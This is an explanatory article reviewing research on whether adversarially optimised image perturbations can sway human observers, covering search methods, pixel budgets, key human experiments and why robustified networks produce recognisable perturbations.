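# Can images be optimised to fool a particular human observer?

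## What counts as fooling a human observer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, using an optimisation procedure, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Usually the classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. The network might label a panda as a gibbon, or a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks more than a decade ago and have not found a way to remove it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still count it among the major failures of machine learning.

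For people, the question is likewise whether an optimiser could find a small change to an image that makes an observer report something different that was chosen in advance, and whether it could do so for one particular observer. Researchers who have run experiments on people disagree about what would count as success, largely because they start from definitions that engineers wrote for machines.

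### How a search finds an adversarial perturbation

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. A classifier turns an image $x$ into a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for every category $c$ it covers. During training, engineers measure the network's error with a loss, usually $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is zero when the correct label has probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the loss.

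An adversarial search swaps the roles: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For each of the 150,528 values, calculus gives the rate at which the log-probability of a chosen category would rise if that value rose a little. The list of these rates is the gradient. The search moves the image a short way along the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats. The total change, $\delta$, is the adversarial perturbation. A targeted perturbation aims at one prescribed category $t$:

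$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \log p(t \mid x+\delta)$$

A targeted perturbation is the one, among all those no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes $t$ most probable. An untargeted perturbation only has to produce a wrong answer, so the search increases the loss for the correct category and accepts whatever category replaces it. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the pixel budget. Whenever a step takes the perturbation over this budget, the procedure brings it back to the limit. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used this method in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* to make images for people, with 200 steps at their smallest budget and 2,000 at their largest. A batch of 100 images took at most five minutes on one graphics processor.

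Researchers still debate why such small changes can mislead a network. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason. They sampled images to which a network gives more than 90% probability for one category and estimated how many independent directions the set extends in. For small colour images of 3,072 values, they estimated about 3,060 directions, against 10 to 20 for real photographs of a category. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every other image, so a short step from any dog photograph reaches an image that the network labels a cat. If the set of images that people would call a cat extends in as few directions as the set of cat photographs, no such short step would make a person see a cat. That is an assumption, because the comparison uses photographs in place of human judgement, and people also recognise cats in sketches and cartoons.

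### Searching without gradients

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's weights, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call white-box access in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the outputs and has to search by trial and error. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built images this way in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 22 candidates at a time, scored each by the networks' output probabilities, and shifted the next batch towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds.

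Nobody can compute gradients through a person, so a search for images that fool a particular person must use either that person's own responses or a stand-in. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) add in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that human answers vary at random and depend on what the person saw before.

The search that Reznik and colleagues ran could use 11,000 evaluations for one image. A person answering every two seconds would need about six hours to give that many responses, and a button press carries far less information than a probability does.

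The stand-in is a guide model, a neural network whose gradients the search uses to compute the perturbation. The experimenter then shows the image to a person and hopes for transfer, meaning an effect on an observer or model other than the guide model. Transfer between networks is common, and an image that misleads five networks is more likely to mislead a sixth. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took this as a hint that such images might also mislead people. Gaziv and colleagues use transfer between networks as a benchmark for human results. They compare their participants with a second network of the guide model's family, trained from a different random start. The comparison is fair because neither the participants nor the second network was used in the search.

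To test how well such a network stands in for people, Reznik and colleagues used four robustified models, which are networks trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small perturbations change their answers less. They made 1,008 images on which two of the four disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched about half of individual choices (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%. The networks' scores had to average about 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks, but they do show that none of the four came out ahead. Seventeen other robustified models, which were not used to make the images, provide a better test. They agreed with participants on 67.3% of choices, while participants agreed with one another on 81.3%. This suggests that the gradients of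 a guide model point in roughly the right direction for people, with a good deal of error.

### What a small change amounts to

Researchers express pixel budgets using one of two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Comparing budgets that use different norms requires a conversion.

Gaziv and colleagues used L2 budgets of up to 30 in most of their tests, on images whose values run from 0 to 1. The largest possible L2 distance between two images with 150,528 values each is the square root of 150,528, or about 388. A budget of 30 spread evenly therefore changes each value by 30/388, or about 0.077 of the full range. This is about 20 of the 256 grey levels that an ordinary image file uses for each value. Two unrelated photographs from ImageNet, the standard research collection, are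 typically an L2 distance of about 130 apart.

An L-infinity limit can also be converted to an L2 limit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) sets its smallest L-infinity limit at 2 grey levels. If every one of 150,528 values moved by the full 2 levels, the L2 change would be 388 × 2/255, or about 3. The study's images were slightly larger, at 256 by 256, which raises the maximum to about 3.5. Both studies describe their changes as small, but their budgets differ by a factor of roughly ten.

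| Study | Limit as published | Grey levels per value | Largest L2 change at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, main condition | L-infinity, 32 levels | 32 | about 49 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, upper end of the low-budget range | L2, 30 | about 20 if even | 30 |
| Wichmann and Geirhos, proposed test | L-infinity, 0.01 | 2.55 | about 3.9 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest condition | L-infinity, 2 levels | 2 | about 3 |

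An L2 budget need not be spread evenly across an image. A budget of 30 also allows 900 values to change from one extreme to the other. That is 300 whole pixels, enough for a solid patch about 17 pixels on a side. An L-infinity limit forbids such large changes to individual values. Neither norm measures how the changes are arranged, which matters a great deal to people. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of up to 30 leave human object recognition intact. Their experiments test whether structured changes of the same size do too.

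### What participants are asked, and for how long they look

Nearly all of these experiments use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Elsayed and colleagues offered two, such as cat or dog, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues offered nine, so guessing would be correct about 11% of the time. With two options, an image that is merely harder to make out will draw more answers for the target category, because the target is the only wrong answer. With nine, an image that is merely harder to make out tends to spread errors across eight wrong answers, so a concentration of errors on the target is harder to explain by poor visibility alone.

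In a forced-choice task, a participant who sees some third thing has no way to report it, a limitation Veerabadran and colleagues note in their own first experiment. The method can also produce misleading agreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined claims that people can tell which label a network will give to an adversarial image. The agreement was weak, varied widely between participants and images, and depended on which answers were on offer. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the experimenters controlled for this and for other details of the design, agreement fell to near chance. A choice is weaker evidence than a percept because someone who has to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat can answer without seeing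 a cat in either.

Presentation time is the other setting to check. Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cuts visual processing short. People then make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small bias toward one answer becomes measurable. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for 200 milliseconds, roughly one fixation of the eyes, with no mask. Veerabadran and colleagues, in their later experiments, left the images on the screen until the participant answered. An effect that appears only in the briefest condition is little evidence that the images would affect someone looking at them normally.

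### Who decides the right answer?

When a machine is the observer, people supply the correct answer. The glossary of Wiyatno and colleagues accordingly defines an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake while looking to a human like a valid input. This definition doesn't work when the observers are people. If human labels define the true class, an alteration that changes everyone's label also changes the true class, so nobody has been fooled. In *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, Kumar (2018) alters a single pixel in a coarse image of the digit 6, less than 1% of the image in L2 terms, and it becomes a 5. He presents this as a small perturbation that dramatically alters human perception, but it could equally be described as drawing a 5.

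Elsayed and colleagues reply that the usual definition rests on a misunderstanding. In their view, an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, but it doesn't have to differ from human judgement or be invisible, since either condition would rule out human cases before any experiment. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a right answer that doesn't depend on human opinion. The right answer is harder to define for a perturbed photograph, because it no longer records a real scene. They claim to fool people who see an image only briefly, and they take the right answer from people who view it with no time limit. They count a response as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, and they keep perturbations small enough that viewers with no time limit generally still give that label.

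They had little evidence that people with unlimited time would still see the original class. They invited readers to inspect the printed images, and they emailed 13 participants about one spider picture that hurried participants often took for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog test without a time limit. Participants misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed images, against 8.9% when the same perturbation was added upside down. Participants usually gave the original answer, which supports the claim that the class had not changed, but the perturbation still increased errors.

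Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the solution cannot cover an image that also misleads unhurried viewers, because no better-placed human judge remains. Gaziv and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring answers against the label of the starting image and describing percepts as disrupted or prescribed, so they don't have to decide what the altered image "really" shows. The limit on pixel changes keeps the result from being trivial, since without it anyone could replace a dog with a cat.

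The problem also eases when the target is a single person. Suppose an altered photograph of a dog leads one observer to report a cat while everyone else still reports a dog. The others' answers then supply the correct label, so we can say the one observer was fooled without circularity. A usable definition of an adversarial example for a human observer would be an image that a search has changed, within a stated pixel budget, so that the observer's answer differs from a reference label that does not depend on that answer. The reference label can come from the clean image, from viewers with more time, or from other observers.

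### The stricter requirement

Wichmann and Geirhos think this standard is too weak. They argue that attacks on networks are a serious problem because a tiny perturbation can move any starting image into any category the attacker chooses, and they want the same standard applied to people. In their example, a perturbation with an L-infinity limit of 0.01 makes a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, whichever the attacker prefers. They conjecture that no perturbation within that limit will make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile, because people recognise objects mainly by shape and a tiny perturbation can hardly change an outline. They say the answer is strictly unknown, and that they would change their minds if a perturbation within that limit fooled people in a forced choice between banana and crocodile, with at least 100 to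 200 milliseconds of viewing at the centre of gaze.

By this standard several familiar ways of being wrong about pictures drop out:

- **Hard images.** Every perceiver errs on some photographs, and nobody had to search for a perturbation to produce the error.
- **Ambiguous figures.** The duck-rabbit supports two readings from the start, and the trick belongs to that drawing. Nobody can apply it to an arbitrary holiday photograph.
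- **Visual illusions.** The Kanizsa triangle, in which people see edges that are not there, depends on one particular arrangement of shapes. Wiyatno and colleagues draw a further contrast: people craft illusions by hand, whereas an algorithm computes adversarial examples.

Wichmann and Geirhos allow that a human adversarial example, if found, could count as a new kind of illusion. They do not think Elsayed and colleagues found one in their brief-glimpse experiment. Participants identified clean images correctly only about 75% of the time, the perturbations were of intermediate size, and the paired categories were closely related, such as cabbage and broccoli.

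This is a fair description of that experiment but a demanding definition. The figure of 0.01 comes from what misleads an undefended network, and nothing suggests that human vision is vulnerable at the same scale. Some machines would also count as not fooled on most images. The strongest network that Reznik and colleagues tested classifies 79.7% of clean test images correctly and still classifies 62.3% correctly under attack at a limit of about 0.016, so for most images it has no known adversarial example of the required kind. The proposed test also doesn't specify how many "crocodile" answers would refute the conjecture. If 55% of answers were "crocodile", that would show an influence on choice, but hardly anyone would say that those people had seen a crocodile.

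### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose that an experiment does find such an influence. The result could support any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that people in general can be swayed. An average over many participants is enough to show this, and most experiments report one. Gaziv and colleagues pooled the answers of 119 people and required only two participants per image. But an average does not show how the effect is distributed across people. If 55% of answers in a two-way choice follow the perturbation, everyone may be slightly swayed, or one person in ten may follow it every time while the other nine guess.

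The claim that an image can sway one particular person needs separate evidence. An experimenter has to test that person many times and show that their answers match the target category more often than chance and inattention would produce. Even then, the effect may not depend on anything specific to that person, because an image that works on almost everyone will usually work on them too.

The strongest claim is that one person can be swayed by images that would not sway others. To support it, an experimenter has to make images for a particular person and show that they affect that person more than images made for somebody else do. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images near the border between two of a network's categories will look different to different people. If such an image splits a group in half, it shows that observers differ,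 but the experimenter still has to predict which half a given person will fall into and choose the image accordingly. Gaziv and colleagues list as an open question which of their perturbations work on all humans and which are idiosyncratic.

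## Do images made to fool machines also sway people?

Until 2018, researchers generally assumed that the perturbations that mislead neural networks have no effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues ran the first careful test with 38 participants, who saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second. Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later tested about 390 people in each of four experiments, with no time limit and much smaller perturbations. Both teams found that the perturbations push people's answers in the same direction as networks' answers, by a few percentage points on average. The later paper's Experiment 1 presents the 2018 data again, so it isn't a replication.

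### Ten networks and a brief glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues built their guide model as an ensemble, averaging the log-probabilities of ten convolutional networks. A perturbation computed on one network may exploit quirks of that network alone. A perturbation that fools all ten has to rely on features they share, and people might use some of those features too. The experimenters kept an altered image for the main test only if it fooled all ten networks.

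The experimenters also placed a "retinal layer" in front of the networks. This layer blurs an image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when it looks at the centre. They based the amount of blur on measurements of the macaque visual system and on the participants' distance from the screen (61 cm). Without the blur, the search could have put much of the perturbation into fine detail near the edges, where participants could not have seen it.

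Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The search altered every image so that the networks mistook it for the other member of its pair, such as a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues removed photographs in which colour gave the answer away, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs. Participants practised with long exposures and feedback before the brief displays began.

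Any added pattern makes a photograph somewhat harder to recognise, so a rise in errors proves little by itself. As a control, the experimenters turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version keeps the same size and nearly the same statistics, but its details no longer line up with those of the photograph. On two networks outside the ensemble, the upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

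People also made more errors with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rate. According to the supplement to the 2018 paper, 22 of 35 participants showed the difference for the pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. That makes 61 of 91 cases, where chance would give about 45. We can't tell from the counts how many of the other 30 were unaffected and how many were affected but had an unlucky run of trials.

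Veerabadran and colleagues point out a weakness in the flip control. An upright perturbation lines up with the animal, so it may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, whereas a flipped one often falls elsewhere. Upright perturbations could therefore cause more errors by hiding those parts, even if participants saw nothing of the target category.

Another condition in the 2018 experiment addresses this problem better. The experimenters perturbed a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat", and made participants choose between those two answers. Both answers were wrong, so hiding parts of the airplane gave participants no reason to prefer either. They still chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. The perturbations were slightly larger in this condition,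 at 40 grey levels instead of 32. The bias was clear in the fastest third of answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that participants answered quickly when the perturbation had worked on them and they felt sure.

They also looked through the images and found that the search had broken up some edges, strengthened others, changed textures, and used dark regions, where a small change in pixel value is easier to see. They didn't run a controlled test of which changes mattered.

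### Can people guess the machine's label?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess how a machine had labelled images that other researchers had made purely to fool machines. Many were "fooling images", patterns that depict nothing but that a network confidently labels as a bagel or a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone told most participants that a machine had named each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the name.

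In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a random label from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants picked it more often than chance. Seven more experiments used harder choices and other kinds of image, including handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. In each, between 81% and 91% of participants beat chance. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence of general agreement between people and machines.

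*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the 2020 reply by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, objects to that measure. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels on 48 trials will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this count, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. In the two experiments with 48 labels, 88% and 90% of the real participants did, but none of the 335 matched the network on as many as half of the images. The reply therefore uses the average share of images on which people and networks agreed.

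| Images and task | Choices | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
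| Altered digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The averages also hid large differences between images. When there were 48 labels to choose from, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 fooling images, while a few others looked like what the network had named. For example, one pattern that a network called a chain-link fence would look like a chain-link fence to most people.

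Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they changed only the wrong answers. A network had labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. If the other three options were picked at random from the list, a participant could choose "volcano" because nothing else was orange. The experimenters replaced them with a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can also produce a glowing orange curve. Across ten images, participants' agreement with the network dropped from 49.8% with random options to 28.5% with well-matched ones (chance was 25%). The network chose from all 1,000 of its labels, including these, and was still more than 99% confident.

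Changing the image had an even larger effect. For each category, the experimenters chose the fooling images that an earlier group had found most and least like that category. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. On the experimenters' own static-like images, agreement was at chance overall, and no single image did reliably better. Finally, they selected images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the options were well matched.

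Zhou and Firestone established that most participants can see some of what drives a network's label. The reply does not overturn this finding, but it shows that people usually pick up something coarse, such as a colour or a curve, which narrows the possibilities without singling out one. A person who notices such a feature can beat chance against random alternatives without knowing what the picture is meant to be. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could name most of the target categories without a list.

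One remedy is to let participants say they can't identify the image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test screen with ten category buttons and a separate "Cannot tell" button. The stated reason is that once an image has lost most of its information, a plain forced choice mixes true recognition with lucky guesses.

Most of the images in this dispute were also far from subtle. Some of the altered digits had as many as 14% of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda photograph, where the perturbation is often too small to change what a monitor displays. They attributed this to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main reason for the mismatch between people and machines in general, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could partly decipher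 and others that they couldn't.

### Nearly identical pairs, with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues changed the task to test whether subtle perturbations have any effect at all. People who can look at a photograph of an omelette for as long as they like will call it an omelette, even with a faint pattern added. The experimenters therefore showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat. Since both versions showed the same omelette, the omelette itself couldn't determine which one people chose.

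The guide model was an ensemble of six networks. Participants worked online, on screens of unknown size and at unknown distances, so the search looked for perturbations that kept working when the image was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shifted or resized. The pixel budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, all smaller than in the brief-glimpse experiment. Three experiments differed in what the two versions were:

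| Experiment | Photograph shows | Versions side by side | Participants | Choices above 50%, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The target, e.g. a cat | More cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something else | Perturbed towards cat, and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else | Perturbed towards cat, and perturbed towards truck | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

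The result of Experiment 2 might arise only because the search makes a cat less cat-like by blurring it and more cat-like by sharpening it. Experiment 3 controls for this by comparing a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same size and statistics. Mirroring left to right is a stricter control than turning the pattern upside down, because the two sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. Even so, a perturbation can be more visible in one orientation than in the other, and participants might pick the more distorted picture. In a separate check, the unmirrored versions did look more distorted, but this did not account for the choices.

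The design of Experiment 4 removes that worry. Participants saw the same kind of image pair in alternating blocks, choosing the more cat-like image in some and the more truck-like image in others. Anyone who always preferred the more distorted version would be right for one question and wrong for the other, and would average 50%. To score above 50%, participants had to change their answers with the question. However, the questions are odd, and participants may have interpreted them in different ways.

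The bias appeared for all four target conditions in each experiment and grew with the amount each pixel was allowed to change. It was present even at a limit of 2 grey levels, where participants in Experiment 4 chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to find the perturbations did so on 85.3% of trials when given a similar two-way choice. The images that swayed this network most also tended to sway people more, though the correlations were weak (between 0.13 and 0.29).

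We can infer very little about any one participant from an average of 52%. Each person gave 96 scored answers, or 24 per budget if the trials were divided evenly. Someone guessing on 24 two-way questions will typically score within about 10 percentage points of 50%. Based on the published effect size, the spread between participants at the smallest budget is roughly 11 points, so guessing alone could account for nearly all of it. A bias of 2 points is detectable only because averaging over 389 people reduces the uncertainty to about half a point. The result is sound for the group, but it doesn't show how the effect varies between people.

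In a follow-up, Veerabadran and colleagues found that some images swayed separate groups of participants, to varying degrees. At least part of the effect therefore comes from the image itself and carries over to new viewers.

### Choosing the more cat-like image is not seeing a cat

Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people easily keep these two judgements apart. A standard classifier can't express this difference because it can only assign labels. A participant who has to choose the more cat-like of two omelettes can't express it either.

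Comparing two images is also far more sensitive than naming one, as a simple model of noisy judgement shows. Suppose that an image provides some amount of evidence for "cat", and that this amount varies from one look to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two versions differ by $\Delta$ on average, the viewer will pick the one with more cat evidence with probability

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

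where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 56%, the middle of the interval for Experiment 4, corresponds to a difference of about $0.21\sigma$. How little an omelette resembles a cat doesn't enter into the formula, because it is the same for both versions.

When the viewer sees one image and has to name it, that resemblance matters a lot. Suppose the evidence in the original photograph falls $3\sigma$ short of what the viewer needs to say "cat". Chance variation will produce that answer about 13 times in 10,000. Adding $0.21\sigma$ raises this to about 26 times in 10,000, so the viewer still says "omelette" almost every time. The $3\sigma$ gap is only an illustration, but the same perturbation can produce a measurable preference in the other task while causing almost no naming errors.

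This fits Veerabadran and colleagues' observation that participants made relatively few mistakes when classifying single images, even at the largest perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. The perturbation had affected how people compared images without changing what they thought the images showed. If fooling someone means getting a wrong answer from them, most of these participants were not fooled.

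### Which properties of the network matter

Veerabadran and colleagues next asked whether some networks make better guide models for people than others. They compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network, or transformer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image and builds up from local patterns, a design based partly on the visual cortex. A transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. The two models had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3% and 86.6%.

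Perturbations made with convolutional and self-attention networks both swayed participants in a repeat of Experiment 4. People followed the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The retinal layer, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, made no reliable difference in the later experiments either. Because such different designs both work, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the overlap with human vision arises mainly because people and networks both learn the statistics of natural photographs, and less from any resemblance between a network's wiring and the brain's.

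Experiment 5 compared the two types of model directly. Each of 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each model towards the same category at 16 grey levels, and chose the one that looked more like that category. They chose the self-attention model's version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

The self-attention model's greater reliance on shape may be the reason. Researchers measure this reliance with images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, recording which object the network's label matches. The label matched the shape in 46.9% of cases for the self-attention model and 41.7% for the convolutional model. The self-attention model's perturbations also contained more edges, many of them along the contours of the original picture. Participants were somewhat more likely to choose the version with stronger edges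 (a correlation of 0.16).

The preference in Experiment 5 is much larger than the bias in Experiment 4, but it is weaker evidence about categories. Both versions had the same target, so participants never faced a reversed question. A general liking for pictures with more visible structure would produce the same result. The experimenters found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but a preference for more visible edges could still account for the result.

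### Newer networks

Transfer between machines has advanced since these experiments. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes perturbations with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and shows altered photographs that commercial image searches and vision-language models identified as chickens. Their answers changed completely, even though these systems weren't used to compute the perturbations. The demonstration covers only machines, so it doesn't replace the human results, but it makes the gap between 52% and 85% look less like a peculiarity of older networks.

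In their 2026 experiment, Reznik and colleagues compared newer robustified models with people, using pictures from an image generator instead of altered photographs. Participants had no time limit and also reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Once the analysis accounted for people's confidence and the strength of the networks' predictions, the two convolutional models weakly matched human choices, but the two transformers did not.

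That contrasts with the preference for self-attention images in Experiment 5. Both findings can be true, because Reznik and colleagues used robustified models and images built to make networks disagree, while Veerabadran and colleagues used ordinary models and small perturbations. But the contrast means we shouldn't expect transformers in general to be the better guide to human vision.

These experiments all measure how well a network's perturbations transfer to people, which may understate how vulnerable people are. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on ordinary noise or natural variation. People do make such mistakes, but the argument doesn't imply that they share their adversarial examples with networks. Elsayed and colleagues also allowed that people with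 more time to look might be highly vulnerable to images that their networks couldn't find. A bias of a few points could therefore mean either that people are hard to fool or that the network was bad at finding images that fool them. One way to tell is to repeat the search with robustified models, whose perturbations look more meaningful to people.

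## Can small image changes alter what people see at ordinary viewing times?

In 2023 Gaziv and colleagues repeated the search with robustified models, and the effect on people was far larger than a few percentage points. They showed altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and limited the pixel changes to a size at which random noise has almost no effect. About 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When they designed the changes to make people see a chosen animal, about 60% of answers named that animal. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, although the networks shared one design and differed only in their training.

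### Training a network on its own adversarial examples

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on photographs. Adversarial training lowers its average loss on the worst versions of those photographs that a small perturbation can produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

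where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ with labels $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget allowed during training. The maximum inside the brackets is an untargeted adversarial search, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate:

1. The weights stay fixed while a short gradient search looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image in a small batch.
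2. The perturbed images stay fixed while the weights move a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The labels don't change, so a perturbed dog still counts as a dog.
3. The next batch gets a fresh search, because the old perturbations suited the old weights.

The formula uses the worst possible perturbation, but a short search might find a weaker one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests that a much worse perturbation would be hard to find by following gradients. Training is slow because every update needs its own search. Gaziv and colleagues used seven search steps per update for their main network, and their training runs took about eight days on four graphics processors.

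### Why the gradients become recognisable

Changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for a target category usually produces a grainy copy of the starting image. The same search with an adversarially trained network produces an image that people can recognise as the target category.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the difference with an artificial problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many faint features. Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 away from zero, on the side of the label. A single faint feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A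 classifier can therefore do very well by averaging the faint features and ignoring the strong one.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature stays right 95% of the time. Adversarial training leads to that classifier, which is somewhat less accurate on clean examples than the original.

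The averaging classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 faint features, so a step along it looks like static. The robust classifier's gradient lies entirely on the strong feature, so changing its answer means changing something conspicuous. Tsipras and colleagues argue that real networks behave similarly. People ignore small pixel changes, and training a network to ignore them too pushes it towards the features that people use.

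Adversarial training may not be essential for producing recognisable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the image. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* examines the reverse question. Later authors describe its answer as a partial yes, because training a network to have recognisable gradients can make it more robust.

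A geometric account comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They treat natural images as a thin surface inside the space of all possible pixel values. Let $f$ be the network's score for a category, and split its gradient into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ pointing away from it. A small amount of random noise $u$ changes the score by roughly $\nabla f\cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that leaves the surface, then

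$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}\approx\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If noise that leaves the surface hardly changes the score, the left side is small, so the gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface. A step along the gradient then leads from one natural-looking image towards another. The mathematics doesn't explain why adversarial training should produce this property, since the training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally. Srinivas and colleagues give arguments that it does, but they base the claim on their experiments. They also distinguish weak from excessive robustness, with the best-aligned gradients in between.

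Ordinary networks have some of this structure too, hidden under noise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed untargeted perturbations for 200 photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. The average for a shark photograph showed a shark-shaped pattern. Participants who saw only the averaged patterns, with the contrast raised, picked the right category from a list of 20 about 81% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

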